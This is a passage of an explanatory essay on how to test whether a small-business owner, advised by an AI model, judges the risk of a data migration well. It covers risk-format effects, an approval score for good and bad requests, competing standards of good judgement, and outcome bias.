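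Owners' choices should depend on the probability, not on how it is worded. The developer could test this by showing 200 owners "10 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000" and another 200 "0.1% against 0.01%". If 110 of the first group and 106 of the second choose to migrate now, the format probably makes little difference. If 150 of the second group do, the format has changed the decision for about a fifth of owners, roughly the same effect as relative figures had in the statin trial.

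Each owner should see only one version, because earlier questions can affect later answers. In the COVID-19 study, each person rated five risks in a single format. The risk "1 in 100" is worded the same in the "1 in x" and "x in 100" formats, but people given the "1 in x" format rated it as far more dangerous than people given the other. The difference disappeared among people who saw that risk first.

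An owner who ignores all the figures will also give the same answer in every format, so a stable choice is good evidence only if the same message passes the tenfold test.

The developer can test individual decisions by having the assistant ask about values before it shows any probabilities. If it asked afterwards, the owner might choose a figure that defended her decision. The assistant could ask, "What loss in cash would be as bad for you as losing the business?" Buying the test makes sense if her figure is above about £3.9 million, so her choice doesn't fit her answer if she says £10 million and migrates now, or says £2.5 million and buys the test. Few people have such a figure ready, so a mismatch is a reason to ask her about it, not to overrule her.

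### Good plans and bad plans

Another test mixes requests that the owner should approve with requests she should refuse. Her score is the share of good requests she approves minus the share of bad ones she approves. If she sees ten of each and approves nine good requests and two bad ones, she scores 90 − 20 = 70 points. This is better than counting correct decisions, because approving everything or refusing everything scores zero instead of ten out of twenty. In the approval-interface study, scores ranged from about 37 points for prompts with a short description to about 62 for prompts that stated a consequence.

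The plans have to be good or bad whatever the owner's values. A clearly bad plan would be to pay £4,000 for a "priority" migration that destroys the records in 10 of 10,000 cases, when an otherwise identical free migration destroys them in 1. A clearly good plan would be to pay £5 to reduce the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. These are easy cases, so a high score doesn't show that she can handle a hard one, such as whether to pay £4,000 for the same reduction.

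The developer should report both kinds of error, approving bad requests and refusing good ones, alongside the score. In ordinary use, perhaps 95 of 100 requests are good, so an owner who approves everything will be right 95% of the time, but her five mistakes may cost more than the other 95 jobs save her.

### What counts as the right decision?

In hard cases, whether the owner weighed the risk correctly depends on which standard of good judgement the tester uses. If the standard is expected value, she should migrate now, because plan A has the lower average loss. The answer may be different if the standard is her own attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a risk-averse agent as one that prefers a high chance of a decent outcome to a lower chance of a better one. It describes a risk-seeking agent as one that accepts a much higher risk of failure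 for a large enough gain. A third standard is her considered judgement, meaning what she would choose after thinking calmly about the facts and the objections.

Each standard can condemn a choice that another approves. In this table the owner is cautious by temperament and faces the original figures.

| What she does | Expected value | Her risk attitude | Her considered judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
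| Buys the test and still agrees with her choice a week later | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Buys the test, then realises that the shop needs the £4,000 more for a new roof | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Migrates now because she is tired of reading | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Migrates now after deciding that her usual caution costs her too much | Right | Wrong | Right |

Calculating expected value shows when someone is paying only out of fear, but it suits repeatable decisions, and the owner has only one shop to lose. The £3.9 million threshold partly accounts for this because it depends on how much she would mind losing it.

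The owner's attitude to risk is a natural standard for an assistant that acts on her behalf, but it can excuse almost anything, since she can call it caution when she neglects probability or boldness when she dismisses the danger. Her attitude may also not be the only one that matters. Rethink Priorities points out that AI agents with a reckless attitude to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, and asks what limits society should set.

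The owner's considered judgement is a standard that allows for both her values and her mistakes, but it is the hardest one to observe. She might change her mind again after more thought, and an assistant that guided her reflection could influence the result. A modest test is to ask her again the next day, after she has read the best case for the other plan. She has time for this before Sunday's switch-over, as long as the backup test hasn't started.

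The three standards agree on more than the table shows. Under any of them, it is hard to defend paying more for a plan that is worse in every way, changing a choice because 0.1% was rewritten as 10 in 10,000, or treating a chance of 10 in 100,000 the same as 1,000 in 100,000. The tests can therefore detect these errors without settling which standard is correct. They can also check how the owner chose between plans A and B at the original figures, but they can't mark her choice right or wrong.

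### Why the outcome proves little

The outcome doesn't show whether the owner weighed the risk correctly. If she migrates now and loses everything, people will say she was reckless, and if all goes well, they will say the test would have been a waste. Judging a decision by its result in this way is called outcome bias. Under plan A, 9,990 of 10,000 owners keep their records, including some who never read the warning. The 10 who lose them may include some who fully understood the risk and had good reasons to accept it.

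One result is also weak evidence about the assistant's estimate. Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand that the true risk was 100 in 10,000, and a 99% chance that it was 10 in 10,000, as the assistant stated. A permanent loss is ten times as likely under the higher figure, so one loss raises that 1% to about 9%. This is a good reason to investigate, but the original estimate is still probably right. One safe migration barely changes the odds, because it was very likely under either figure.
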